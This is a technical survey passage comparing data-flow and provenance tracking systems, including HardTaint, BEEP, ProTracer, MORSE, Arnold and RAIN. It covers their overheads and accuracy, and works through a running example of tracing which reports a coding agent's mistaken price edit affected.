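According to *Sdft*, researchers have mainly tried to speed up tracking by moving the tag operations out of the program and running them in parallel, or by handling several instructions at a time.

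TaintPipe takes the first approach. The monitored program keeps only a compact record of the path it takes through its code. Other threads divide this record into segments and process several at once. If the tags from the previous segment aren't ready, a thread uses symbols in their place and fills in the real tags later. Ming, who describes TaintPipe in a dissertation, found that it completed the tag analysis 2.38 times faster than a conventional tracker on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of demanding programs, and 2.43 times faster on common utilities.

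The program still slows down because it has to produce the record. In 2024, *HardTaint* compared published figures for TaintPipe and for StraightTaint, which logs the run and works out the tags afterwards. Over 15 utilities and SPEC programs, the average overhead was 164% for TaintPipe and 195% for StraightTaint. The wait for the tags was then 2.9 times as long as the program's run with TaintPipe and 8.5 times as long with StraightTaint.

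### Analysing the program before it runs

Many instructions can never touch tagged data, and a tracker that identifies them in advance doesn't need to monitor them. SelectiveTaint does this, but it has to be cautious, so in HardTaint's tests it still monitored about 70% of instructions. Its overhead averaged 547% across the 17 programs it could handle. It failed on four others, including the PHP interpreter and MySQL, whose analysis it had not finished after 120 hours.

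*AirTaint*, by Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), instead reduces the work of tracking the instructions that remain. It treats a basic block, a run of instructions with no branches in or out of the middle, as a single step. Before the program runs, AirTaint simulates each block to find its inputs and outputs, works out which inputs affect which outputs, and inserts code that updates all the tags together. By comparison, libdft adds 16 instructions to track a single subtraction.

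*AirTaint* reports average speed gains of 1.53 times over SelectiveTaint, 216 times over the Taint Rabbit and 509 times over libdft. The libdft figure is hard to interpret because libdft slowed bzip2 about six times, so a tracker that ran the same job 509 times faster would finish long before the untracked program. The comparison may use very short runs, in which Pin's start-up takes most of the time, or count only the time that tracking adds. *AirTaint* gives no slowdown relative to an untracked program, so its results do not show how much slowdown an investigator should expect.

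### Hardware traces and a second server

HardTaint combines advance analysis with Intel Processor Trace, a feature of some Intel processors that records which way a program branches at very little cost. The tracker also needs to know which memory addresses the program used, and recording all of them is expensive. HardTaint saves time by working out many of them from others:

1. It analyses the program and picks out the few branches and register values from which it can calculate the rest.
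2. It adds instructions to the program that record those values.
3. The program runs, and the processor writes the trace to memory.
4. A fast network link carries the trace to a second server, which reconstructs the run and passes the tags along.

HardTaint cut the share of monitored instructions from about 70% to 11%. Its overhead averaged 9.06% across 21 workloads, ranging from 1.09% for scp to 20.56% for a program that plays the board game Go. The overhead was 11.54% for PHP and 13.73% for MySQL. On the same hardware without HardTaint's extra analysis, the average overhead was 80%, and the processor lost part of the trace on 20 of the 21 workloads because it produced data faster than memory could accept it.

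These are the lowest overheads measured for general byte-level tracking among recent systems, but they exclude the work done on the second server. That server had 48 cores and used 64 threads to deliver the tags an average of 0.58 seconds after the program finished. A simpler, sequential version of the same analysis took more than five times as long as the program's own run. The trace arrived at about 1 GB per second, so an hour-long run would produce several terabytes.

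The advance analysis is another obstacle for coding agents. It took 18 seconds for gzip but more than five hours for PHP and seven and a half for MySQL. *HardTaint* treats it as a one-time step, which is reasonable for software that stays the same for months. An agent that recompiles a large program every few minutes would need a new analysis each time. The method suits scripts better, because one analysis of an interpreter such as PHP's can serve every script it runs.

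HardTaint's accuracy tests checked whether it could detect eight known security flaws. They did not cover tracing output to positions in a file, so the 9% figure may not hold for tags as detailed as DataTracker's.

### Tracking inside the interpreter

A tracker can also follow the values that a script handles instead of machine instructions. Shar, the JavaScript tracker described in *Mystra*, builds the tag rules into the program that runs the script. In July 2026 its developers reported a slowdown of 1.85 times on 20 small packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Two trackers that rewrite the script to add tracking code, NodeMedic-FINE and NodeMedic, were 42 and 51 times slower than Node.js alone. Jalangi, which also rewrites scripts, was 29 times slower even without tracking in this test.

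Part of Shar's slowdown comes from turning off Node.js's most powerful code optimiser, which Shar does not yet support. That alone makes scripts take 1.28 times as long, and the tracking multiplies this by 1.44. On average, the scripts took 126 milliseconds instead of 68.5. This is encouraging for an agent's short scripts, given that DataTracker took more than a second just to launch a program.

But scripts this short spend much of their time starting up, which may hide the slowdown from tracking itself. Shar's developers did not measure long calculations, where they expect higher overhead. Shar also tags whole values instead of bytes, so if a script reads prices.csv as one piece of text, the tag cannot single out the lamp's price. When an agent's script calls a compiler or a search tool, following the data through that program requires another tracker.

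## Splitting a process into smaller parts without following every byte

Like LLVMTrace, which logs function calls, several other methods fall between process-file graphs and byte-level tracking. They are designed to separate a process's inputs with little more overhead than logging its system calls.

### Cutting a process at its event loop

Servers, browsers and mail programs spend most of their time in an event loop, which waits for a request or a mouse click, handles it and waits for the next one. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes BEEP, a system that divides a process into execution units, one for each pass through the loop, and gives each unit its own node in the graph. An output then depends only on what the same unit read before writing it.

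Lee and colleagues studied more than 100 open-source programs and found that separate passes through a loop mostly handle separate tasks. *ProTracer*, by Ma, Zhang and Xu, explains that BEEP looks for loops that are near the top level of the program, make system calls for input or output, and account for most of the running time. BEEP then adds special system calls to the compiled program to mark where each pass starts and ends.

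One request can involve several units. For example, a server's main thread may queue a request for another thread to handle. BEEP looks for these hand-overs by running the program on sample inputs and analysing which memory locations carry work from one unit to another. It adds special system calls at the hand-overs too.

ProTracer (2016) keeps BEEP's units but logs much less. It makes a log entry only when a process changes something outside itself, for instance by writing a file, sending data or starting another process. At other times it just updates a set of tags. In simplified form, with T[u] for the tags of unit u, the rules are:

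- **A unit starts:** T[u] ← {process}
- **The unit reads file f:** T[u] ← T[u] ∪ {f}
- **The unit writes file f:** log f together with T[u]
- **The unit writes to a marked memory location a:** T[a] ← T[u]
- **The unit reads from a:** T[u] ← T[u] ∪ T[a]

Each file tag also has a timestamp. The rules are similar to those for bytes, but one set of tags covers the whole unit, so ProTracer doesn't have to process individual instructions.

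### Two requests to one server

Suppose a web server replaces the nightly job and produces the price and stock reports on request. The agent alters prices.csv before the requests arrive. The table omits tags for the network connections.

| Step | Event | Tags on the current unit | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First request arrives | {server} | none |
| 2 | Server reads prices.csv | {server, prices.csv} | none |
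| 3 | Server writes the price report | {server, prices.csv} | price report ← server, prices.csv |
| 4 | Second request arrives | {server} | none |
| 5 | Server reads stock.csv | {server, stock.csv} | none |
| 6 | Server writes the stock report | {server, stock.csv} | stock report ← server, stock.csv |

A process-file graph would also link the stock report to prices.csv, because the same process read that file at step 2. The reset at step 4 removes this false dependency. After 200 such requests, the process-file graph would contain 20,100 derivations, while the graph of units would contain 200, all of which are real.

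The n-by-m problem remains within each unit. The original nightly job has no event loop, so ProTracer would treat its entire run as one unit and flag all three reports.

### Two requests that share a cache

Resetting the tags can also remove a real dependency. For example, the server might cache the prices in memory after the first request, then use them to answer a second request for a list of the most expensive products without reading the file again.

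| Step | Event | Tags if the cache is unmarked | Tags if the cache is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 1 reads prices.csv | unit 1: {server, prices.csv} | unit 1: {server, prices.csv} |
| 2 | Request 1 stores the prices in the cache | cache: none | cache: {server, prices.csv} |
| 3 | Request 2 starts | unit 2: {server} | unit 2: {server} |
| 4 | Request 2 takes the prices from the cache | unit 2: {server} | unit 2: {server, prices.csv} |
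| 5 | Request 2 writes the list | list ← server | list ← server, prices.csv |

If BEEP doesn't mark the cache, a search for outputs of prices.csv misses the list, even though the list shows the lamp at 400. A process-file graph would have included the list. BEEP will probably mark the cache only if one of its sample inputs made one request reuse another's data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a missed hand-over breaks the causal path. In *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues had to add sample inputs for several programs, including Firefox, to stop BEEP from losing dependencies this way.

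Marking the cache reduces precision because the cache receives the unit's whole set of tags. If the first request had also read stock.csv before storing the prices, the list of expensive products would appear to depend on stock.csv. The problem is worse if the mark covers a location that every request both reads and updates, such as a counter of cache entries. Each request then passes its tags to the next, so splitting the process into units no longer keeps the requests' tags apart.

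Files can also connect units. A web server typically adds a line to the same access log for every request, which would link the requests to one another. ProTracer therefore ignores log files that a program opens at start-up and keeps open. If another program later drew a chart from the access log, the trace would not reach the chart.

### What the tests of units measured

Ma and colleagues ran BEEP and ProTracer together for a day on five machines, each used differently. BEEP's logs averaged about 1 GB per machine, and ProTracer's averaged 13 MB. In separate speed tests, ProTracer added less than 7% to the running time of server programs and less than 3.5% to that of other programs. Linux's standard audit system, which BEEP relies on, added as much as 43%.

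Ma and colleagues tested ProTracer's accuracy by staging five attacks and tracing their sources and effects. ProTracer's results matched BEEP's and what the researchers already knew about the attacks. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, a dissertation on BEEP and related tools, reports that BEEP captured the minimal causal graph in every attack case studied. These results are good, but they cover a small number of attack paths and do not measure how often dependencies are false or missed for ordinary files.

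For an attack through a back door in a file server, BEEP's graph contained 37 files and ProTracer's contained 66, because BEEP does not log the files that a program reads while starting up or shutting down. Many programs read their settings and libraries only at start-up, so BEEP could miss the effect of an agent's change to either. ProTracer logs these reads. It also keeps the server's own tag on each unit, which lets an investigator connect that unit's outputs to the altered settings.

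### Letting the analyst choose the unit

Loading one web page can take many event-loop passes in several of a browser's threads, so a pass does not always match a task that a person would recognise. MPI (Multiple Perspective attack Investigation) lets the analyst choose a more meaningful unit, such as a browser tab, a website or a document.

Alhanahnah and colleagues explain the method using the text editor Vim, with each open file as a unit. A developer marks three things in the source code:

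- the variable that points to the current file
- an expression that identifies the file, in this case its full path
- any channel that carries data between files, such as Vim's internal clipboard.

The compiler then adds code that signals each switch between units. If someone copies the lamp's price from prices.csv into notes.txt, the clipboard's mark lets MPI link the two files, which it would otherwise treat as unrelated. In multithreaded programs, developers also mark the data structures that represent work for background threads, so that each piece of work keeps the label of the tab or document it came from.

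Alhanahnah and colleagues compared ways of dividing a file server's activity into units, using a case in which the administrator had accidentally exposed classified files. BEEP made each command a unit, and its graph had 962 nodes. MPI's graph had 224 nodes with one unit per connection and 78 with one unit per user. The smaller graphs are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. If a user downloads ten files and later uploads an unrelated one, a unit that covers everything the user did will link the upload to all ten downloads.

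MPI added less than 1% to the running time of most programs, on top of the overhead of the recorder it worked with. Across 13 attack cases, it found the correct root causes, and its graphs had on average 8% fewer nodes and 17% fewer edges than BEEP's and ProTracer's. Again, the tests did not count false or missed dependencies.

The main obstacle is preparing the programs. Ma (2017) lists the need for source code and partly manual annotation among MPI's limitations. Firefox needed 36 annotations. The later autoMPI searches for the variables to mark, and in tests on 12 programs it found all the main ones, with an average precision of 72.5%. That figure applies to places in the source code, not links in a provenance graph. For Vim, only three of the 35 variables autoMPI suggested were right.

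*Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes another approach, for Windows, that finds units without modifying programs. It combines the system's own event logs with a model of each program's event loop.

### Following program objects

Instead of dividing up a process's run, a tracker can follow larger pieces of data than bytes. In 2016, Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis*, attached tags to program objects, such as a number, a field in a record or an array. Their system, PoL-DFA, works as follows:

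1. A compiler extension gives each basic block in the program a number and adds code to log it.
2. The program runs, producing a list of block numbers, while Linux's audit system logs its system calls.
3. A separate analyser reconstructs the sequence of instructions from the block numbers and passes tags from object to object. It takes the names of files and network addresses from the system-call log.

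The list of blocks does not include the values that the program used, so the analyser often cannot determine which element of an array an instruction read or changed, and it gives the whole array one set of tags. PoL-DFA can link each report to the right file if the nightly job keeps the contents of its three input files in three arrays, but if the job collects all its numbers in one array, every report may appear to depend on all three files. In either case, PoL-DFA cannot identify the lamp's price as the source, because its tags identify only the file or network connection that data came from.

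Programs often reuse an area of memory for one file after another. When new data is written from the start of such an area, PoL-DFA removes all the old tags. It could then miss a dependency if the new data is shorter than the old and the program later uses the rest of the old data. When new data is written into the middle, PoL-DFA keeps the old tags but flags them as possible.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on two staged investigations involving web and file servers. In one, an employee had leaked a confidential file, and PoL-DFA reduced the graph from 50 nodes to 6. In the other, someone had overwritten an important file, and it reduced the graph from 12 nodes to 5. The right person's computer could be identified from both reduced graphs.

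Xiao and colleagues conclude that the analysis was 100% accurate because neither graph contained any links flagged as possible. But the absence of flags shows only that no recorded link was uncertain in that way. The analysis could still have missed implicit flows, which PoL-DFA does not track, so the agent's effect on the word "REVIEW" would not be recorded.

Logging slowed server programs by 4.24% on average and by less than 10% in every test, not counting the later analysis. The method requires recompiling every program, which makes it awkward for an agent that uses whatever tools are on the computer.

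### Reconstructing data flows from a processor trace

*PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022) removes the need to recompile by using Intel Processor Trace, which HardTaint also uses. Unlike HardTaint, PalanTír leaves the program unchanged and uses symbols for unknown addresses, such as "wherever the first field of this record points".

Before a program runs, PalanTír examines the compiled code and picks out the functions that could carry data from an input call to an output call. This excludes 85% of the code on average. It then summarises how each remaining basic block changes the tags. If a block copies register b to register a and then adds register c to it, the summary is

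T[a] ← T[b] ∪ T[c].

After the run, PalanTír uses the processor's trace to work out which blocks ran and in what order. It applies their summaries in that order and adds the results to the system-call log. In the resulting graph, each write is connected only to the reads that supplied its data.

Zeng and colleagues tried the advance analysis on 15 Linux programs. It took from about 12 seconds for the web server Lighttpd to 55 minutes for the compression program zip. They also staged four attacks involving seven of the programs: wget, Nginx, curl, Pure-ftpd, cp, Lighttpd and Sendmail. PalanTír identified the sources and destinations with no false positives or false negatives. RTAG, which tracks bytes during a later replay, was equally accurate but took 4 to 27 times as long to analyse the data.

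This is better evidence of accuracy than the smaller graphs of the other methods, although it covers only the files and connections in four planned attacks. PalanTír follows chains of addresses only to a fixed depth, to keep the analysis it does in advance manageable. It needed a depth of at least two to give correct answers for several of the seven programs, including Nginx and Lighttpd. In a program with more deeply nested data, it could miss a real dependency without warning. It also treats an array as a single object and has the usual difficulty with implicit flows.

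PalanTír's average overhead was 3.7% on common Linux programs and 4.5% on the SPEC CPU2006 benchmark, where one program reached 28%. The baseline already had Linux's audit system turned on, so these figures exclude the overhead of logging system calls, which Ma and colleagues found could be much larger. Recording everything on one server for a week produced roughly 98 to 112 GB of trace a day. The trace can be deleted once the analysis is complete.

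Scripts are another problem when tracking agents. PalanTír prepares its summaries before a program runs, so it has none for machine code that the program generates while running, as JavaScript engines do. It could therefore lose track of data that passes through a Node.js script. Its accuracy on Python scripts is also unknown, because none of the 15 test programs was a language interpreter.

### Tags that fade

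MORSE (2020) works on existing audit logs and needs neither modified programs nor a processor trace. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, keep each process as a single node but weaken its tags over time and distance. A MORSE tag is a score for trustworthiness and does not identify a source. The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as suspicious. (MORSE has a similar score for secrecy.)

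Let S be the score of a process that MORSE considers benign, and F the score of a file:

- **Reading:** S ← min(S, F)
- **Writing:** F ← min(S + 0.2, F)
- **As time passes:** a score that starts at v₀, below 0.75, rises towards 0.75 according to

vₙ = v₀dⁿ + 0.75(1 − dⁿ)

Here n is the number of time steps, and d is a number below 1 that controls how quickly the score approaches 0.75. Hossain and colleagues chose d so that the gap between them halves every quarter of a second.

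Suppose a file has a score of 0. A program reads it and immediately writes a second file, which gets a score of 0.2. Another program uses that file to write a third, which scores 0.4, and the next program's output scores 0.6. The last file does not count as suspicious, so tracking stops there.

The reasoning comes from computer security, where malicious data usually has to exploit a weakness in a program to take control of it. The exploit either works quickly or fails, and it is unlikely to work on several programs in a row. MORSE does not weaken the tags of processes it classifies as malicious, so an attacker's own program cannot clear its score by waiting.

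Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on ten kinds of attack that an independent team had carried out in exercises for the US defence research agency DARPA. Fading tags made the graphs 35 times smaller on average (geometric mean). One shrank from 13,100 nodes to 24, while another stayed at 11 nodes. The researchers found that no relevant nodes were missing.

MORSE's alarms were much less precise than its graphs. The two sets of recordings started with 1.69 million and 0.59 million alarms, of which only 126 and 425 were real. Fading cut the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 on average, so well over 99% of the remaining alarms were still false. MORSE groups and ranks them to make them easier to review.

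Fading can also lose real dependencies. When Hossain and colleagues raised the amount added at each write above 0.25, MORSE began to miss attacks in which data from the internet passed through a pipe before reaching a file. It also missed more attacks when they made scores recover more than four times faster.

The security reasoning does not apply to an agent's mistake. A wrong price doesn't need to take control of a program to spoil a report, and it remains wrong however long the program takes. Suppose prices.csv has a score of 0 after the agent's edit, and the nightly job overwrites a trusted price report t seconds after reading the prices. The report's new score is

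0.75(1 − 2^(−t/0.25)) + 0.2,

which passes 0.5 after about 0.18 seconds. If the job spends a whole second calculating averages, the score is 0.90 and MORSE does not flag the report.

Treating the agent as malicious would only partly help. A harmless program that a malicious process starts, such as a compiler, falls into an intermediate category. Its score never rises above 0.45, but MORSE adds 0.1 when the program writes a file, so the file's score can still pass 0.5. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that analysts can remove the category and rerun the search.

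### One tool call as a unit

An AI agent also works in a loop. The agent software sends the conversation so far to a language model, receives a request to use a tool, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Each tool call has a clear start and end, so it looks like a ready-made execution unit.

Resetting the tags between calls works well when one command does all the reading and writing. Suppose an agent runs one script that makes the price report from prices.csv, then another that makes the stock report from stock.csv. If the agent's process received the first script's output, a process-file graph could link the second script to prices.csv. The reset would remove that false dependency.

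It fails when the agent reads a file in one call and uses its contents in another. The table applies ProTracer's rules to four calls, first with a reset at each call and then with the conversation treated as a marked memory location.

| Call | Action | Tags with a reset | Tags with the conversation marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read prices.csv | {agent, prices.csv} | {agent, prices.csv} |
| 2 | Read stock.csv | {agent, stock.csv} | {agent, prices.csv, stock.csv} |
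| 3 | Write a summary of the prices | {agent} | {agent, prices.csv, stock.csv} |
| 4 | Write a note about the stock | {agent} | {agent, prices.csv, stock.csv} |

The summary gives the lamp's price as 400, but with a reset it has no link to prices.csv. The price reached call 3 through the conversation, which the agent's process holds in memory, as the web server held its cached prices. Marking the conversation restores that link but also creates a false one from prices.csv to the note about the stock.

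The false links build up as the session continues. If each call reads one file and writes one output based only on that file, 96% of the recorded derivations are false after 50 calls, the same share as in a process-file graph. Giving each message its own tags would not solve this, because the language model receives all the messages together and any of them could influence its reply. If the agent software replaces old messages with a summary, the summary needs the tags of every message it replaced.

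Other state can also carry over from one call to the next. Some agents keep a command-line shell open throughout a session. If one call sets a variable in that shell that turns on tax, and a later call runs the price report, the printed prices change even though the calls exchanged no files. A test server the agent started earlier may still hold old data in memory.

A larger unit, such as the whole session, is therefore safer for tracing dependencies, but it links more outputs to inputs they did not use. If an agent passes part of a job to a second agent with its own conversation, the second agent's run could form a smaller unit, with the instructions it receives and its final answer as the marked channels. A session is a clean boundary only if nothing carries over from earlier sessions, such as stored memories or an open shell.

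Labeling each write with its tool call is still useful, because an investigator can then see which request produced it. The agent software would have to mark the start and end of each call, since it may edit a file within its own process without starting another program. If several calls run at once, it would also have to pass the right label to each thread, as MPI does for browser tabs.

None of these ways of splitting the agent's process makes the record more precise once another program reads the altered file. If the nightly job uses prices.csv, the number of wrongly flagged reports depends on how well the record separates the job's inputs.

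## Recording execution first and tracking bytes later

Byte-level tracking can separate the nightly job's inputs, but running every program under it all day would make the computer many times slower, and nobody would consult most of the records. With record and replay, the computer logs just enough about each run to repeat it exactly. If something goes wrong, an investigator repeats the relevant runs with tracking turned on.

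### What an exact replay needs

A processor that starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs will carry out the same instructions with the same results. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Robert O'Callahan, one of the developers of rr, explains that a recorder can therefore ignore what the processor does and log only what crosses the boundary of the process. Devecsery, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Eidetic Systems*, describe a recorder called Arnold, which logs:

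- the order and results of system calls, including any data or random numbers they deliver
- the signals a process receives from the kernel or from other processes, and when each one arrives
- the time, whenever the program asks for it
- the order in which threads take turns using shared memory.

For the nightly job, the log would contain the text of the three input files, the date at the top of each report and the results of other system calls. It would not contain the conversion of "400" to a number or the calculation of the average, because the replay repeats those steps.

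The tracker adds tags during the replay. A tenfold slowdown does little harm then, since nobody is waiting for the program and its clock readings come from the log. But the tracking software must not disturb the replay. Arnold tracks bytes with Pin, which makes system calls and uses memory of its own, so Arnold runs Pin's calls separately from the logged ones and stops Pin from taking memory that the program will need later.

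### Recording a whole machine

PROV2R uses PANDA to record an entire virtual machine. PANDA first saves a snapshot of the machine's memory, then logs everything that reaches the virtual processor from outside, such as data from the disk or network and the interrupts devices use to signal the processor.

Stamatogiannakis and colleagues also tried PROV2R on a licensing problem. Alice downloads some images, uses them in a web page and converts the page to PDF. Her editor wants to know whether the PDF contains any images that need a licence. A coarse graph linked the PDF to three images, but the converter might have read an image and then discarded it. The tagging plugin handles one source file at a time, so the researchers replayed the conversion once for each image.

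Tags from the images reached 285,551, 149,307 and 285,551 bytes of the PDF, while tags from the converter's configuration files reached none. Two different images are unlikely to affect exactly the same number of bytes, and the web page also had a count of 285,551. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues attribute the matching counts to over-tainting by the pointer rule, which PANDA's plugin applies by default. The test therefore supports the conclusion that the converter used the images but doesn't show which parts of the PDF came from which image.

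PANDA is slow while recording, mainly because its emulator is slow to begin with. On the UnixBench tests, recording made the emulator only 1.26 times slower, but virtual machines that used the processor's built-in virtualisation support ran the tests 27 to 32 times faster than PANDA did while recording. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues conclude that PANDA is unsuitable for recording production systems.

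The recordings grew by an average of 2.29 MB per second. At that rate, a machine busy all day would produce around 200 GB, or about 15 GB after the 14-fold compression that Stamatogiannakis and colleagues achieved.

### Recording each process separately

Arnold is a modified Linux kernel that records ordinary programs at close to their normal speed. Each time a process loads a program, Arnold starts a new recording, which Devecsery and colleagues call a replay group. Processes that share writable memory belong to the same group. An investigator can replay one group without replaying everything else the computer did.

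Most of Arnold's design is for keeping the logs small. It saves a copy of a file only when a program first reads it after a change, and later reads refer to that copy. If a program writes a file that nobody reads, Arnold doesn't need a copy, because it can recreate the contents by replaying the program. It also predicts the results of common system calls and logs only the exceptions. These and other methods made the logs for eight workloads on average 411 times smaller than uncompressed logs, while ordinary compression alone made them 6 times smaller.

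Devecsery and colleagues recorded their own workstations for 16 to 25 days, leaving out a few system processes. The four machines needed between 0.8 and 2.6 GB of storage a day. In separate speed tests, Arnold's overhead was below 12% for all but two workloads. One exception was checking out source code from version control, which took about twice as long because Arnold and the program each wrote the incoming data to disk. Putting the logs on a second disk cut that overhead to 15%. Coding agents often download code and packages, so they would probably need a second disk more than most users.

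Arnold also keeps an index of which system call wrote each byte of each file. When the nightly job reads positions 57 to 59 of prices.csv, the log shows which of the agent's write calls produced them. If the agent's editing tool rewrote the whole file, the index would list that tool as the writer of every byte. Replaying the tool with tracking would separate the new price from the text the tool copied.

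### A wrong citation traced forward

Devecsery and colleagues tested a case very similar to an agent's bad edit. A user had entered the wrong paper in full.bib, a bibliography file that several documents shared, and wanted to find everything the error had affected.

Arnold followed the entry through four programs that turned the bibliography into a finished PDF. It found that the user had pasted the entry into a second bibliography and that a Python script had copied it into a third. It also found an email containing a paper with the wrong citation. Arnold correctly left out other papers that had used full.bib without citing the entry, all of which a process-file graph would have flagged.

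The recorded programs originally took 30.3 seconds to run. Replaying them without tracking took 1.6 seconds because a replay skips waits for the user and the disk. The full query took 110.7 seconds, including about 80 seconds to run the programs under Pin with almost no analysis. Devecsery and colleagues report no false positives but do not report checking for missed dependencies.

The investigator can choose the propagation rules after the event. Arnold offers four sets, each of which includes all the links found by the one before:

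1. copying only
2. copying and arithmetic
3. copying, arithmetic and table lookups
4. all of these and influence through branches.

Devecsery and colleagues used the third for the bibliography. An investigator who suspected that the agent's price had changed an "OK" to "REVIEW" could try the second, find no link, and then replay the same recording with the fourth. A live tracker that had used the wrong rules would have lost the evidence.

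### RAIN's route from processes to bytes

Arnold replays each group that a query reaches, which can take a long time when many programs have handled the altered file. *Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses a process-file graph to reduce the number of replays. RAIN builds on Arnold's recorder and makes every newly launched program record itself. This answers an objection from Stamatogiannakis and colleagues, who argue that recording individual processes requires knowing in advance which ones will matter.

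An investigation in RAIN goes through these steps:

1. **Build the coarse graph.** RAIN turns the system-call log into a process-file graph.
2. **Choose a trigger.** The trigger is the suspicious file, process or event where the search begins. It may come from an outside warning, a security rule or a comparison between a file and an earlier copy.
3. **Prune the graph.** RAIN keeps only the nodes that it can reach from the trigger, going forward, backward or between two chosen points.
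4. **Check the order of reads and writes.** RAIN applies the ordering rule to each remaining process. If the process first read an input after its last write to an output, RAIN rules out the link without a replay.
5. **Replay with tracking.** RAIN fast-forwards to the first relevant read, tags the incoming bytes and stops at the last relevant write. It checks all the uncertain links in a process in a single pass.
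6. **Move to the next process.** Only the outputs that received tags become sources for the next replay.

For the nightly job, the trigger is the altered prices.csv. The ordering rule again cannot rule out any of the three links. RAIN replays the job once and finds tags from prices.csv only in the price report. It then examines programs that read the price report and skips those that read only the stock or hours report.

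By default, RAIN links two files if even one byte passes from the first to the second. This can create false dependencies over several steps. Suppose a program copies the furniture average from the price report into a morning summary. The agent's edit affected only the lighting average, but RAIN would link prices.csv to the price report and the price report to the summary. RAIN can optionally store the source tags for every byte of a shared file in a separate tag file. The next replay loads those tags and could show that the furniture average is unconnected to the lamp. This takes longer because RAIN can no longer skip parts of the run between the original source and the final output.

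Ji and colleagues describe RAIN's tracker as following some influence through indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program calculates. An ordinary test such as `price > 100` usually compiles to a direct branch, so RAIN might still miss the "REVIEW" label.

### How many of the coarse links were false

Ji and colleagues measured false dependencies in five staged attacks, with background activity that included everyday programs such as Firefox. For each attack they ran a backward query, a forward query and a point-to-point query, and the table gives the rates in that order. The last two columns cover only the point-to-point query. A process group is the unit that RAIN replays.

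| Attack | Length of recording | False dependencies, coarse graph | False dependencies after tracking | Process groups tracked | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser add-on steals and alters files | 3 h 2 min | 67.0%, 55.6%, 69.1% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 34 of 720 | 51 min |
| Program scans the network | 2 h 38 min | 70.3%, 84.7%, 66.6% | 23.4%, 13.0%, 0% | 13 of 138 | 24 min |
| Program sends screenshots | 1 h 13 min | 90.5%, 82.1%, 77.4% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 5 of 99 | 6 min |
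| Program takes camera pictures | 39 min | 32.0%, 29.8%, 44.2% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 19 of 141 | 18 min |
| Program records sound | 30 min | 39.7%, 48.2%, 29.3% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 11 of 310 | 16 min |

In the coarse graph, between 29.3% and 90.5% of the dependencies were false, with a median of 66.6%. Under the n-by-m formula, the highest rate matches a process in which each output uses about one input in ten, and the lowest matches one in which each uses about seven in ten.

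The two recordings shorter than 40 minutes had rates below 50% for every query, and the three longer ones had rates above 55%. Five attacks are too few to separate the effect of time from differences between programs, but the pattern is consistent with processes accumulating inputs as they run. A coarse graph of an agent's full working day could easily have higher rates.

The forward query for the browser add-on is most like searching for what an agent's write affected. The add-on had altered a spreadsheet, which a finance program then used to produce reports. Pruning reduced the graph from 19,634 nodes to 1,822, and tracking then reduced it to 46. More than half of the coarse links were false, and RAIN removed them all.

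The false-dependency rates after tracking appear to understate the share of RAIN's remaining links that are false. Ji and colleagues divided the number of false dependencies by the number of potential ones, which they counted by assuming that each output depends on every earlier input. They appear to have used the same denominator before and after tracking. If so, in the backward query for the network scan, 29.7% of the potential links would be real and 23.4% would be false links that RAIN still reported. False links would then make up 23.4 / (23.4 + 29.7), or 44%, of its remaining links. The same calculation gives 46% for the forward query. Ji and colleagues traced these errors to over-tainting when tags spread through branches.

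Ji and colleagues also do not name any independent record of the real dependencies, so they seem to have used RAIN's own tracking to decide most cases. If the tracker missed a real influence, that influence would appear in the table as a false dependency that RAIN had correctly removed. The table has no column for missed dependencies, so it provides little evidence about recall.

Across the five attacks, RAIN tracked 82 of 1,408 process groups, or 5.8%. The share varied from 3.5% to about 13%. The share would probably be higher for a file that many programs read, such as a shared library or settings file.

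### What the recording and the investigation cost

RAIN's recording added an average of 3.22% to the running time of SPEC CPU2006, whose programs mostly compute. The overhead was 5.35% for parallel programs running on four cores. It reached up to 50% for copying, downloading, compiling and loading a web page, which are closer to a coding agent's work.

RAIN produced 2.5 to 4 GB of logs a day during ordinary desktop use. Compiling a single system library produced 740 MB, about three times the size of the finished library, because RAIN also saved temporary files. An agent that rebuilt a similar project 20 times in a day would add nearly 15 GB.

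A rough calculation shows when postponing the tracking is worthwhile. Let H be the hours of computing in a recording, s the slowdown from byte-level tracking, r the recording overhead, p the share of the computing that each investigation replays and q the number of investigations. The extra computing time is

live tracking: (s − 1)H

record and replay: rH + qpsH

Suppose H is 10 hours, s is 10, r is 5% and p is 6%. Live tracking then adds 90 hours. Recording adds half an hour, and each investigation adds 6 hours. Live tracking would take less time overall only if someone investigated the same 10 hours about 15 times or more. This assumes the replayed processes ran for an average length of time, and replaying a long browser session could take far longer.

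Record and replay also moves most of the work to another computer. Ji and colleagues analysed the recordings on a separate machine with four times as much memory, and several machines could share the replays.

### Following data between computers

RAIN treats every other computer as a black box, so if the agent works on a laptop and the nightly job runs on a server, the trail ends at the network connection. *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to several computers with a system called RTAG.

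The main difficulty is that two programs often exchange data in both directions. To tag what the server receives, an investigator needs the tags from the laptop's replay. But the laptop's next message may depend on the server's reply, so each replay has to keep waiting for the other. RTAG avoids this by giving incoming bytes temporary tags, which lets the replays run at the same time. Afterwards, it replaces the temporary tags with permanent ones that identify the computer, file and position.

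RTAG must also match the bytes one computer sent with those the other received. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, delivers bytes in order, so RTAG counts them. It can't match the system calls one by one, because a sender might use five calls of 2,000 bytes and the receiver ten calls of 1,000. For UDP, a simpler protocol that can lose messages, RTAG adds a four-byte sequence number to each message.

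Temporary tags can be much smaller than permanent ones. A permanent tag takes 208 bits, but a replay that needs to distinguish only n input bytes can use

⌈log₂ n⌉ bits.

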